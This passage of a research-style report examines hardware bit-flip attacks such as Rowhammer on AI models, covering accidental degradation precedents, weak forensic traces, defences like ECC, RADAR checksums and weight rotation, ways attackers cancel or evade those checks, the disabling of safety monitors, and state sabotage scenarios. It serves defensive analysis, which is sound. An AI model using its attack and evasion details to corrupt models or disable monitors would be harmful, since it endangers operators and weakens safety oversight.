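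| Bug | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| An error in generating tokens | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code |
| A compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out |

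The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others saw none.

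Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines. The compiler bug was especially confusing because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

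The company took about 30 days to fix the routing bug and eight days to remove the one that produced foreign characters. This difference is only weak evidence that obvious damage gets attention sooner, because three bugs overlapped. The episode is much stronger evidence that a well-resourced company can take weeks to find a fault that affects a small share of requests.

Anthropic later promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another accidental decline in spring 2026. Three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April worsened the assistant's work, and the company had reversed or fixed them all by 20 April. The model and the servers that ran it were sound. Neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first, and one bug took more than a week to find and confirm. Using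 a broader set of tests, Anthropic eventually traced a 3% drop to an instruction to write shorter answers.

### Faulty chips in large fleets

Accidental hardware faults are common enough that an operator who finds wrong results has good reason to suspect a bad chip before an attacker. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that manufacturing defects cause about 1,000 in every million of Google's data-centre chips to corrupt data silently. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine. Meta gives a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

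If about one accelerator in 1,000 is defective, a fleet of 10,000 would contain about ten bad chips. In Google's tests, the median defective accelerator produced about one wrong result every 45 days of checking. Errors this rare are hard to catch as they happen. Google found only 12% of the defective machines of one type before putting them into service.

Finding the rest takes continuous effort. Meta tests its whole fleet thoroughly every 45 to 60 days and runs a quicker set of tests that covers it within days. It reports that small errors are harder to detect than large ones and need extensive debugging. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case in which engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the faulty GPU machines. According to *LLM-PRISM*, Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

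Newer hardware can check some of its own calculations. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes an accelerator that repeats randomly chosen calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle, then compares the results. This has identified defective units that every other test missed.

However, most of these methods detect chips that calculate incorrectly. After a Rowhammer attack on a model's weights, the processor still multiplies correctly, but it multiplies the wrong numbers. It would pass the tests and get the same wrong answer when it repeated a calculation. A company that is very good at finding defective processors can therefore still miss a bit-flip attack.

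### What evidence remains after a restart

The best evidence of an attack is the damaged memory. If the operator copies it before restarting, they can compare it with the original weights to see which bits changed. Accidents rarely hit the bits that do the most damage to a quantised model, so finding a few flipped bits that a gradient-based search would also have chosen would be strong evidence of an attack. This evidence is weaker for a floating-point model, because a single accidental flip in an exponent can ruin it.

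A restart usually destroys this evidence, and restarting is the natural response to a model that has begun to produce nonsense. What survives depends largely on ECC. According to Lin and colleagues, a detected but uncorrectable error on their GPUs leaves an entry in the system log that gives its location. The failing row is also permanently replaced. For corrected errors, the card reports only a count, not which bits flipped, so a silent triple flip looks like another successful correction.

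These records can show that memory failed, but not who caused it. The weak cells remain, so an operator could hammer the same memory and see whether the same bits flip, but that would show only that an attack was possible. A Rowhammer program reads memory it is allowed to read, so it can run without leaving any record of forbidden access. A cloud company could check which customers were using the machine at the time, but that would only narrow the list of suspects. An attacker who gained root access could also delete the logs.

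Some physical attacks leave more evidence than others. An inspection after a laser attack would reveal the opened chip package, while a voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse may leave only signs that someone opened the casing.

Even when a machine is plainly faulty, the owner often doesn't find out why. Mitra and colleagues report that proving a chip defective can take experts several months, so Google replaces most suspect chips. It sends fewer than 10% back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the manufacturer can't reproduce the fault. If a GPU marks itself as defective after a Rowhammer attack, the owner could easily return it under warranty without ever looking for an attacker.

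## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Because an attack is hard to prove afterwards, operators gain more from preventing bit flips or limiting their harm. Some defences work in the memory itself. Others check the model as it runs, make it less sensitive to wrong bits, or repair it after damage.

### Error correction

ECC is the obvious first defence, because workstation GPUs already have it and many owners leave it off. On an RTX A6000, its check bits use 6.25% of the memory, according to the GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues. ECC also slows the card by about 3% to 10%, depending on the workload.

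GPUThor took over a computer despite ECC, and Lin and colleagues cite similar successes against DDR3 and DDR4 main memory with ECC. They therefore call ECC an insecure defence, but it still repairs most flips. Four banks of their A6000 had about 57,000 flips with ECC off. With it on, only 95 errors got past its repairs, and all but one of those visibly stopped the card. For most operators, that protection is well worth losing a few per cent of speed. Some devices don't have ECC, including the Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots, according to Wang and colleagues in *Aegis*.

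A stronger code could repair more flips. *BARE-AI* estimates that repairing t flips in a block takes about t × log₂(n) check bits, where n is the length of the whole block. For 128 bits of data, each repairable flip needs roughly 8 check bits, so repairing two flips would take about 12% extra memory and repairing three about 19%. The paper treats this growth as a reason to prefer other defences. But 94 of the 95 errors on the A6000 were double flips, so a code that repaired two and detected three would have dealt with all of them, using about twice as much memory for check bits as the present code. Owners can't change the code themselves because it is part of the card's hardware.

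### Better refresh

Newer memory standards try to fix the weakness that decoy rows exploit. Under refresh management, introduced with DDR5 in 2020, the memory controller counts activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller pauses normal traffic so that the chip can recharge endangered rows. The chip still has to identify those rows, which is the step where target row refresh failed.

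Per-row activation counting gives each row its own counter, stored in a few extra cells, and the chip adds one to it whenever the row opens. If a count gets too high, the chip makes the controller wait while it recharges the neighbouring rows. Decoys no longer help, because a hammered row's count rises however many other rows the attacker uses. However, updating the counters slows each activation, and an attacker could trigger the pauses on purpose to slow the memory down for everyone.

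JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, added per-row counting to DDR5 in April 2024 and to LPDDR6, a new low-power type, in July 2025. Its HBM4 standard of April 2025 includes more precise refresh management, in which the controller specifies the row whose neighbours need recharging. These features protect a machine only if both its memory and its processor use them, and owners can't add them to older modules. It is unclear how many machines had them switched on in late 2026.

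### Keeping the attacker's data away from the model

Rowhammer affects only nearby rows, so separating data in memory can protect it. Yan and colleagues describe two systems that do this in main memory. ZebRAM puts guard rows between the rows that hold data, so that bit flips land where they do no harm. If every second row is a guard, half the memory is unavailable for ordinary use. Siloz wastes less memory because it gives each virtual machine a separate section of the chip and doesn't need guards around every row.

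A customer can rent a whole GPU instead of sharing it, which removes the neighbour who might hammer the model's memory. This can be expensive, since a small model may leave most of the card idle. Multi-Instance GPU lets customers share a card while keeping them in separate memory banks, but the workstation cards with known bit flips don't support it. Neither option protects against a malicious program in the customer's own system.

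Confidential computing, which NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported since the H100, protects a customer's data from other customers and from the cloud company. Its encryption is less useful against depletion. Processors commonly encrypt main memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and if one encrypted bit flips, the whole block decrypts to random data. The attacker can't choose the new values, but if the block holds eight 16-bit weights, each has an even chance of getting a 1 in its top exponent bit, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. Encryption alone could make a floating-point model easier to ruin, though nobody seems to have tried this on a real model. Some processors also check each block for changes, which would stop the bad data from reaching the model.

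### Checksums over groups of weights

If a bit flips anyway, the software may be able to notice before the wrong weight does much harm. RADAR, a defence for quantised models, divides the weights into groups and computes a checksum for each group before deployment. It recomputes the checksums while the model runs and looks for differences. The simplest checksum is a sum:

| Group of four weights | Stored integers | Sum | Outcome |
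|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, −35, 7, 50 | 42 | The software keeps 42 for comparison |
| Sign bit of the first weight flips | −108, −35, 7, 50 | −86 | Caught |
| Sign bits of the first two weights flip | −108, 93, 7, 50 | 42 | Missed |

The first flip subtracts 128 and the second adds it back. RADAR uses a secret key in its calculation so that an attacker can't easily tell which flips cancel, but it keeps only two bits of each result to save space.

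In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) cite a detection rate of 96.1% for RADAR on ResNet-18, with less than 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of memory. They add that one more fault, in the stored checksum, would defeat it. HASHTAG, a related method, replaces the checksum with a hash, a short fingerprint that rarely stays the same after a change. Its reported detection rate on the same network is 100%, with even lower overhead. However, it checks only the layers it ranks as most vulnerable, so an attacker can still target the others.

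Liu and Chen simulated a stronger attacker who knew the whole RADAR defence. In each of three language models, they took a single bit flip known to ruin the model and added a second flip in the same group to cancel the first one's effect on the checksum. RADAR detected none of these pairs.

RADAR's repair step can also do more harm than the flips. It disables any group of weights in which it finds an error, and each group in these tests held 512 weights. When Liu and Chen flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits at random, about 70% of the groups would have contained at least one flip. Llama-2-7B failed in 0.1% of trials without a defence and in every trial with RADAR. Liu and Chen acknowledge that RADAR is not meant for such heavy random damage, but the result shows the risk of automatically switching off large parts of a model.

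### Bait, code checks and monitors in the chip

NeuroPots checks fewer weights by planting bait. It enlarges the outputs of a few "honey neurons" so that a gradient-based search picks their weights first. The software then monitors only those weights and restores them from a clean copy in protected memory. Yan and colleagues cite a 93.3% success rate on a ResNet-20, with 9.7% more running time and a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy. The bait works only on attackers who search by gradient. It would not affect Abumandour and colleagues' attack, which flips random bits in the biases, or FrameFlip, which changes a shared library.

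*BitShield* guards networks compiled into stand-alone programs. It monitors the gradients while the program runs and stops the program if they leave their normal range. A checksum protects the checking code. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, it stopped 97.9% of code attacks on a ResNet-50 and made the program 8.22% slower. They note that it doesn't work on quantised models because it can't compute gradients for them.

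*BARE-AI* (October 2026) proposes building a monitor into the AI chip. Counters record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, and a small classifier compares them with a profile of the uncorrupted model. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. Its overhead stays the same however many bits the attacker flips.

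In simulated attacks on 32-bit models, the defence detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips but only 70% to 75% of flips in the fraction bits, which rarely do much harm. It also detected at least 93.8% of attacks whose flips were chosen to keep the statistics looking normal. Detection was weaker on language models, at 74% for BERT-Large.

False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. When a single random bit was flipped, the monitor caught 91.3% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. If it judged each request separately, it would raise about 42 false alarms per 1,000 requests on a healthy device, so an operator would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

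*BARE-AI* would add an estimated 10% or so to the time per inference, under 3% to energy use and under 4% to chip area. Using only 20 counters cuts the extra time to 6.3%, with 93.6% detection. The overhead estimates come from chip-design software, while the detection tests imitated the counters on an ordinary GPU. The defence would have to be built into future chips, so it can't protect existing accelerators.

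### Storing weights so that one flip is not enough

In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping one bit turns 5 into −3. Velčický and colleagues store each weight as a longer pattern. In their 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, which differ in all seven places, and any two valid patterns differ in at least three. Patterns differ most for numbers that differ only in the sign bit in ordinary storage, because about 80% of the flips in their simulated attacks on 8-bit weights hit that bit.

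With this defence, attackers needed about 12 times as many bit flips when the model used 8-bit weights and about 7 times as many when it used 4-bit weights. The model keeps its accuracy and needs no retraining, but it takes up 50% to 125% more memory. That may be acceptable for a small network in a device, but for a large language model it could mean buying 50% more GPUs.

Against Rowhammer, the gain may be greater than a factor of 12. To turn one valid pattern into another, an attacker needs at least three weak cells within a single weight, and all of them must flip in the right direction. GPUThor found just two triple flips within 128 bits in four banks of its most vulnerable card. With fewer than three flips, the pattern is invalid and the decoder can reject it, provided the decoder itself is intact. Velčický and colleagues assume that it sits in flash memory, which is reasonable for a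 small device but not for a server, where programs run from DRAM.

An older approach is to retrain the network with weights of only +1 and −1, so that a flip can never produce an extreme value. Wang and colleagues report that degrading such a model takes 40 to 300 times as many flips. The defence requires a full retraining and, by Yan and colleagues' figures, lowers accuracy by about 3% to 4%. It can also make an attack easier. In one test, it reduced the number of flips needed to plant a backdoor from 206 to 50.

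### Making the attacker's target uncertain

*Aegis* attaches extra classifiers to a network's inner layers, so that an input can leave early once one of them is confident enough. The software randomly chooses which exits each input can use, so even an attacker who knows the method can't predict which layers will decide the answer. Wang and colleagues also trained the exits on simulated flips. In their tests, *Aegis* cut the success rate of targeted attacks to between a fifth and a tenth. It is probably less effective against depletion, because a fault in the first layer reaches every exit. The extra classifiers can more than triple the size of a small network, and Yan and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 1.2%.

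Yan and colleagues' own method, ObfusBFA, hides critical weights much as it hides critical code. When the model loads, the software inserts dummy neurons and layers that don't affect the answers but move the real weights to new places. Ten bit flips that cut an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.84% to 0.10% had no effect on the protected one. The defence increased a ResNet-20's running time by 6.6%.

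They also tested an attacker who knew about the dummies and flipped the surrounding bits as well. ResNet-50 again lost almost no accuracy, but two smaller networks dropped by about nine points, to between 75% and 76%. The method would do little to protect a floating-point model. GPUHammer ruined such models without locating any particular weight, because corrupting any one of many weights was enough. Dummy neurons shift the data by whole weights, so a weak memory cell that held a top exponent bit before would still hold one.

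### Rotated weights for language models

Rotated Robustness, the defence by Liu and Chen, reduces the effect of the extreme internal values that make some weights in language models critical. A layer multiplies a list of values x by a grid of weights W. If Q is a rotation and Qᵀ is the rotation that undoes it, then xW = (xQ)(QᵀW), so the software can rotate the values and store matching rotated weights without changing the result. Rotation spreads a large value over many positions. With two positions, (8, 0) becomes about (5.7, 5.7), and with 4,096 positions, the same 8 becomes 8 ÷ √4,096 = 0.125 in each. A flipped weight causes an error of Δw × x, so a flip of the same size now causes one sixty-fourth of the error it would have caused with the full 8. The layer's other values spread out too and can sometimes add up, so rotation usually reduces the error but doesn't guarantee it.

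Liu and Chen compared several defences on the same models. These are the results for an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B, all with simulated flips:

| Defence | Trials in which random flips ruined the model | Flips needed to recreate one known fatal flip | Extra time to read the prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1 | – | – |
| FaR | 0% | 6 | 434% | 118% |
| RADAR | 100% | 2 | 4% | 123% |
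| QuaRot | 0% | 12,341 | 23% | 6% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 6,133 | 6% | 5% |

The times for FaR and RADAR come from Liu and Chen's own GPU versions, while the original designs ran on other hardware. QuaRot is an older rotation method designed to make quantised models more accurate rather than to defend them, but it protected the five largest of the eight models about as well as the new method did. A developer who already uses it may therefore have this protection without knowing.

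Progressive bit search pushed the unprotected models past a perplexity of 100 in 2 to 18 bit flips. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M took 79 flips to pass that threshold and Qwen2.5-0.5B took 99, while the other six models did not pass it in 100 flips. The attacker could see the rotated weights and ran a new search on them.

The figure of 6,133 flips is the number needed to reproduce one particular error after the rotation, and Liu and Chen say a different attack might need fewer. They also allowed attacks only on the 8-bit weights of the main layers. The rotation doesn't cover the scale factors, for example, each of which multiplies a whole group of weights. Once Guo and colleagues could also change the numbers stored in 16 bits, they needed only one flip to ruin each language model they tested, so an informed attacker would probably target those numbers first.

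### Repairing a damaged model

The simplest repair is to reload the weights from a verified copy. Karamat and colleagues point out that this can be slow for a very large model, because storage and networks limit transfer speed, and that the saved copy may also be damaged. Their tool, BitFlipScope, first locates the fault so that the operator has to replace only a small part of the weights.

If a clean copy of the model is available, the tool runs both models on the same text and finds the block of layers where their internal values begin to differ. It then compares hashes of the weights in that block and replaces the weights whose hashes don't match. This restored full accuracy in every test.

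Without a clean copy, the tool slightly strengthens and then weakens each block's contribution and measures the model's loss. The loss changes little for a healthy block, but for a damaged one it rises sharply when the contribution is strengthened and falls when it is weakened. The operator can then switch off the damaged block, because neighbouring blocks in a language model do similar work. After one simulated bit flip, Llama 3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 61% to 3.2% and recovered to 51%, while Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

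That would do as a stopgap until a clean copy arrives. The result is better than that of *BARE-AI*, which repairs a model by resetting unusual weights to their layer's average. This brought ResNet-18 from 0.1% back to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%, but raised a 1-billion-weight Llama model only from 22% to 27%. The Llama result isn't directly comparable with BitFlipScope's, because the Llama model had 100 flips and the two models in the BitFlipScope test had one each.

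### How far the tests resemble a real attack

Almost all the measurements described here of defences applied to models come from simulated bit flips, and several come from small image networks. Velčický and colleagues used two ResNets and a VGG-11, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-32 and a VGG-16, and Yan and colleagues used five networks from the same two families. Only Rotated Robustness and BitFlipScope have results for language models with several billion weights, the largest of which has 14 billion.

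Simulation can make a defence look worse than it is, because a simulated attacker can flip any bit while a real one can flip only those in weak memory cells. It can also make a defence look better than it is, because researchers usually let the attacker change only the part that the defence protects, while a real attacker might target the biases, the scale factors or a software library. Raising the number of flips an attack needs from 10 to 10,000 doesn't help against an attacker who takes over a GPU's memory through its page table.

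An operator can cover much of this more simply by hashing all the model's data and code in memory at regular intervals and reloading them if anything has changed. A cryptographic hash covers biases and scale factors as well as weights, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that cancels the first one's effect on the hash. The operator should keep the correct hash on another machine, where the attacker can't alter it.

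The check takes little time overall because it doesn't have to run for every answer. In Liu and Chen's test, recomputing RADAR's checksums over Qwen2.5-7B added about 44 milliseconds per generated token, which more than doubled the generation time. Running the same check once a minute would take less than 0.1% of the time. A cryptographic hash needs more computation, but even if it took 100 times as long, running it every ten minutes would take less than 1% of the time.

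In the Rowhammer experiments on PCs, each flip took between five seconds and a few minutes, so a check every minute would often interrupt an attack that needs a dozen flips. It couldn't prevent an attack that needs only one flip, but it would limit the bad answers to about a minute's worth.

Wang and colleagues object that integrity checks can't repair anything themselves and need a trusted program to run them. Reloading the model repairs the damage, but the need for a trusted program is a real weakness, since an attacker with full control of the machine could falsify the check's result.

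Hashing also misses faults that leave the memory unchanged, such as those caused by a laser that alters weights only while the chip reads them. Test questions can catch these faults if they persist or keep recurring. A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right when working normally should score 35 out of 50, give or take 3. If faults reduced it to guessing, it would score about 12 or 13. Asking 50 test questions for every 10,000 requests adds only 0.5% to the load, assuming the questions and requests are of similar length.

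For a model in a data centre, ECC, a dedicated GPU, regular hashing and a few test questions probably give more protection for the money than any specialised defence. Rotating the weights is also sensible for language models because it adds so little overhead. In a vehicle or a robot, a minute of wrong answers may be far too long, so a monitor that checks every inference could be worth the extra 6% to 10% of running time.

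## How serious is the threat to AI systems in use?

There appears to be no public report of a bit-flip attack on an AI system outside a laboratory. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, a review of 32 papers that present Rowhammer attacks, states that there is no known case of Rowhammer being used outside academia against any kind of target. Rowhammer has been public for more than a decade.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence that attackers rarely use Rowhammer to take over computers than that they rarely use it to degrade models. Someone who takes over a computer usually steals data or demands a ransom, and investigators then look for the program that let them in. If criminals often used Rowhammer for this, someone would probably have caught them by now. A model that starts giving bad answers prompts much less investigation. The operator restarts it or replaces the card, and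 may never learn the cause.

Suppose victims recognise only one in 20 attacks on their models. Ten attacks would then have about a 60% chance of all passing as ordinary faults (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), but for 100 attacks the chance would be only 0.6%. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and companies may not disclose the attacks they do recognise. Still, the lack of public reports is decent evidence that there haven't been many attacks, but only weak evidence that there haven't been a few.

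### Why an attacker might not bother

An attacker has to run a program on the machine that hosts the model, and that machine must have memory whose bits can be flipped. Most attacks on quantised weights also require a copy of the model. Large AI companies mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on which no published attack of this kind has worked. A company that fills whole servers with its own model also has no outsiders running programs on its GPUs.

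Google paid Lin and colleagues $600 for reporting GPUBreach. Such a small reward suggests that Google saw little danger to its own services, although such amounts also depend on a company's rules.

An attacker who gets this far can usually do something more profitable than degrade a model. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues also stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library on a real GPU. A leading model's weights are also worth stealing because they take hundreds of millions of dollars of investment to produce, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS.

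For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, leave criminals who want money off their list of likely attackers. They consider "model sabotage", their term for attacks that degrade a model's abilities, fairly easy to detect and unlikely at present. They also give direct tampering with weights a low priority, because developers can compare a damaged model with saved copies and their recorded test results.

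The GPUThor team reports gaining full administrator control of a real machine with ECC on. Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky in *GPUThor: an evolution of the Rowhammer idea*, therefore goes too far in calling attacks of this type largely theoretical and in saying the team could not show that corrupted data let them run code of their choice. Root's point that nobody has shown the attack on newer accelerators is better supported.

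### Why the danger may be larger than it looks

Many of the models that smaller companies run are public models or adaptations of them, so keeping weights secret protects few of them. Flipping bits that damage a public model can also damage models adapted from it, as Wang and colleagues showed in simulation. Many services also run the same few models on the same types of card, so an attacker can search for these bits once and use the results against many targets. However, the attacker still has to find the weak memory cells on each card.

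GPU attacks have also improved quickly. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the highest published number of bit flips per gigabyte rose more than 20,000-fold. The latest figure, from Lin and colleagues, is about two-thirds of the 550,000 that the Blacksmith attack had reached on DDR4 memory in PCs. Over the same period, ECC went from a sufficient defence to an incomplete one. Cojocar and Leong (2026) conclude in *Rowhammer*, an article for the chipmaker Intel, that security assumptions have a limited lifespan. All the progress came on cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, however, so the trend can't be assumed to hold for newer hardware.

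Banerjee and Aarne's point about saved copies also doesn't fully apply to models in use. Developers save copies and record test results during training, but a bit flip in a running model changes none of those files. To detect the flip, operators would have to check the running model, and many may not.

An attacker with access to an AI system may sometimes gain more by damaging the model than by stealing it. A leading model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, which makes them hard to copy out of a data centre unseen, as IAPS points out. Damaging a model doesn't require moving any data out. It could suit an attacker who wants a service to fail without being blamed, such as a government that fears retaliation. This motive is plausible, but the attacker would have to rely on the victim not looking closely. Nobody has yet shown on real hardware that a bit-flip attack can produce mild, lasting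 damage.

NVIDIA said in a July 2025 security notice, quoted by The Hacker News, that the risk varies with the memory, the platform, its design and its settings. The harm an attack does also depends on what the model is used for.

### A rented GPU shared with strangers

Suppose a small company rents time on an RTX A6000 to sort customers' messages with a public model, and the cloud provider has left ECC off. Experiments on real A6000s show that another customer on the same card could ruin the model's accuracy. That customer could also take over the whole machine, which would be a more serious problem for the company. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* describes cloud services as the most likely target of the GPU attacks and the risk to individual users as low.

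With ECC on, the company would mostly suffer crashes. Lin and colleagues project that the RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card they tested, would have one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes. If each recovery also took 20 minutes, the card would be out of service half the time. A card marks itself as defective at the ninth error in one memory bank, which at that projected rate would come after about three hours of hammering.

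The harm is limited because the provider can move the company to another machine and load a clean copy of the model, and wrongly sorted messages can be sorted again. The attacker also leaves behind a customer account that could help identify them, although it may be useless if it is under a false name. The provider has more to lose than the company, since an attacker who takes over the machine exposes every customer on it. Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

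### A vehicle or a medical device

Nobody appears to have published a bit-flip attack on the AI of a working vehicle or medical device, so the risk has to be inferred. The main difference from a data centre is how quickly a corrupted model could cause harm. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. If its computer checked the model's memory once a minute, the car could travel more than 800 metres with a model that no longer recognised pedestrians.

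A late answer from an AI system can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *JENGA* (2026) describes how an attacker can make a system's timing unpredictable by exploiting Rowhammer defences that count activations. When a defence pauses memory traffic, the delay is a nuisance on a chatbot's server, but in a vehicle it could postpone the decision to brake.

The main limits on the harm come from the rest of the machine. In a car, a separate radar can trigger the brakes even if the camera's model fails, and a driver may be able to take over. A drug pump can enforce a maximum dose in simple software that doesn't depend on the model. The harm also depends on whether the device can stop safely. A delivery robot can halt and wait for help, but a ventilator has to keep working.

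A failure would be harder to notice in a model that reads medical scans. If the model marked every scan as healthy, doctors who used it to decide which patients to see first would reach urgent cases late. A doctor who still reads every scan would catch most of the errors, but would lose the time the model was supposed to save.

An attacker who can reach such a device usually has simpler ways to sabotage it. The danger is greatest in equipment that runs unattended and acts on the model's answers immediately, with no independent check on them.

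### A model that screens for malware or misuse

A damaged screening model causes harm only if it lets through something it should have blocked, such as a malicious program or a request for help with a crime. That possibility gives attackers a better reason to damage this kind of model than most others. This too is an inference, as there seem to be no published hardware attacks on a working scanner.

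Overall accuracy can hide the damage an attack does to a malware scanner. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious, and a working scanner catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000. Its overall accuracy is 99.895%. If an attack makes it call every file safe, it catches no malicious files, but its accuracy rises to 99.9%.

The operator can detect the problem by counting alarms. A working scanner flags about two files in every 1,000, so the chance that it would flag none of 5,000 is less than one in 10,000. A busy mail server might handle that many files in minutes, but a small office could take weeks. The operator can detect the problem much sooner by regularly sending the scanner a harmless test file that it should always flag.

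Without testing, an attacker can't be sure that the damage will make the scanner label every file safe. The scanner might instead block every file, and users would complain at once. An attacker with a copy of the model could test different bit flips beforehand and choose ones that make the scanner label files safe.

Hardware attacks can also affect language models that screen requests or watch other AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such monitoring as a safeguard because developers may never be certain that a model is free of tampering. A bit flip could make the monitor write gibberish instead of "safe" or "unsafe". If the surrounding software then lets the request through, the safeguard has failed, but if it blocks the request and raises an alarm, the attack causes an outage instead of a security failure. Programming the software to block unreadable answers takes almost no effort,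 and it probably matters more than any special protection for the monitor's weights.

### Sabotage between states

The most serious warnings about AI sabotage concern sabotage by governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The expectation of sabotage would hold both sides back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

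The sabotage they describe could begin in secret. Insiders might tamper with weights or chip factories, or a rival might make GPUs fail more often. They cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a malicious program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open attacks on data centres would come later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that AI projects are easy targets at present because their huge data centres are hard to bury, their chip supplies are fragile and their security is lax.

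Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states can easily misjudge a rival's progress. For example, the capabilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised many American officials in January 2025. A state that misjudges this progress could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project.

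Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
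| All three | about 25% |

The total is the product of the three estimates, which are personal judgements. It covers everything from cyberattacks to missile strikes, so it is almost no help in judging how likely a bit-flip attack is.

Bit flips are poorly suited to this kind of sabotage. MAIM is meant to delay the development of a new model, whereas depletion damages a finished model that its owner can reload. An attacker would also have to find weak cells on each machine separately, so disabling a large fleet this way would take enormous effort. Corrupting software that all the machines share would be more efficient.

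Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a state that never learns who was responsible. That may be true, but the state must at least suspect sabotage. If it blames the damage on a defective chip, it has no reason to slow down.

A bluff might work better than a real attack. Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have planted malicious code in American models, which might stop the US from trusting them in military work. Published hardware attacks could make a similar claim about chips more believable, even if nobody had tampered with the chips.

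The clearest recent case of a state attacking data centres came on 1 March 2026. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks caused regional outages. They show that a state will attack computing infrastructure openly, but they are not evidence of secret attacks on models.

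### Insiders and suppliers

An insider already has the access that an outside attacker struggles to get. Banerjee and Aarne list recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with strong political beliefs and employees with a grudge as possible inside attackers. They rate insider attacks as moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by states, partly because the legal penalties are severe.

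Most insiders would have little need for Rowhammer. An engineer who can write to the model's file could replace it with a damaged one, although a checksum should catch the swap. A bit flip would make more sense for a technician who can run programs or touch the hardware but can't change the file, or for someone who wants the damage to look like a fault.

A chipmaker could in theory add a hardware Trojan to its chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the exploitation of hardware and firmware among the main threats to AI data centres. But a supplier caught doing this could lose customers worldwide. A government that wants to hold back another country's AI can simply block chip sales, which Help Net Security describes as a form of leverage over countries that can't make their own.

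### What a catastrophe would require

For a bit-flip attack to cause a catastrophe, a great deal would have to depend on one model, or on many copies that failed together, and the backup would have to fail as well. The argument that this could happen mixes steps that researchers have demonstrated with others that nobody has:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A few flipped bits ruin a model | Shown on real hardware, including language models with up to about 8 billion weights |
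| An ordinary program takes over a GPU and can alter any model on it | Shown on real workstation cards |
| The same works on accelerators with HBM | Not shown; the published attempts failed |
| The damage to a working service goes unnoticed for months | Not shown for an attack; accidental software faults have lasted for weeks |
| A state secretly degrades a rival's models | Argued from motive and from precedents such as Stuxnet |
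| The damage leads to a catastrophe | Argued only |

The weakest steps depend as much on how people use AI as on memory chips. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage by states to become plausible once AI is central to weapons and their development, and recommend preparing early. If an army relied on one model to detect incoming missiles, an enemy would have a strong reason to try almost any method of sabotaging it, including an expensive one that worked only once.

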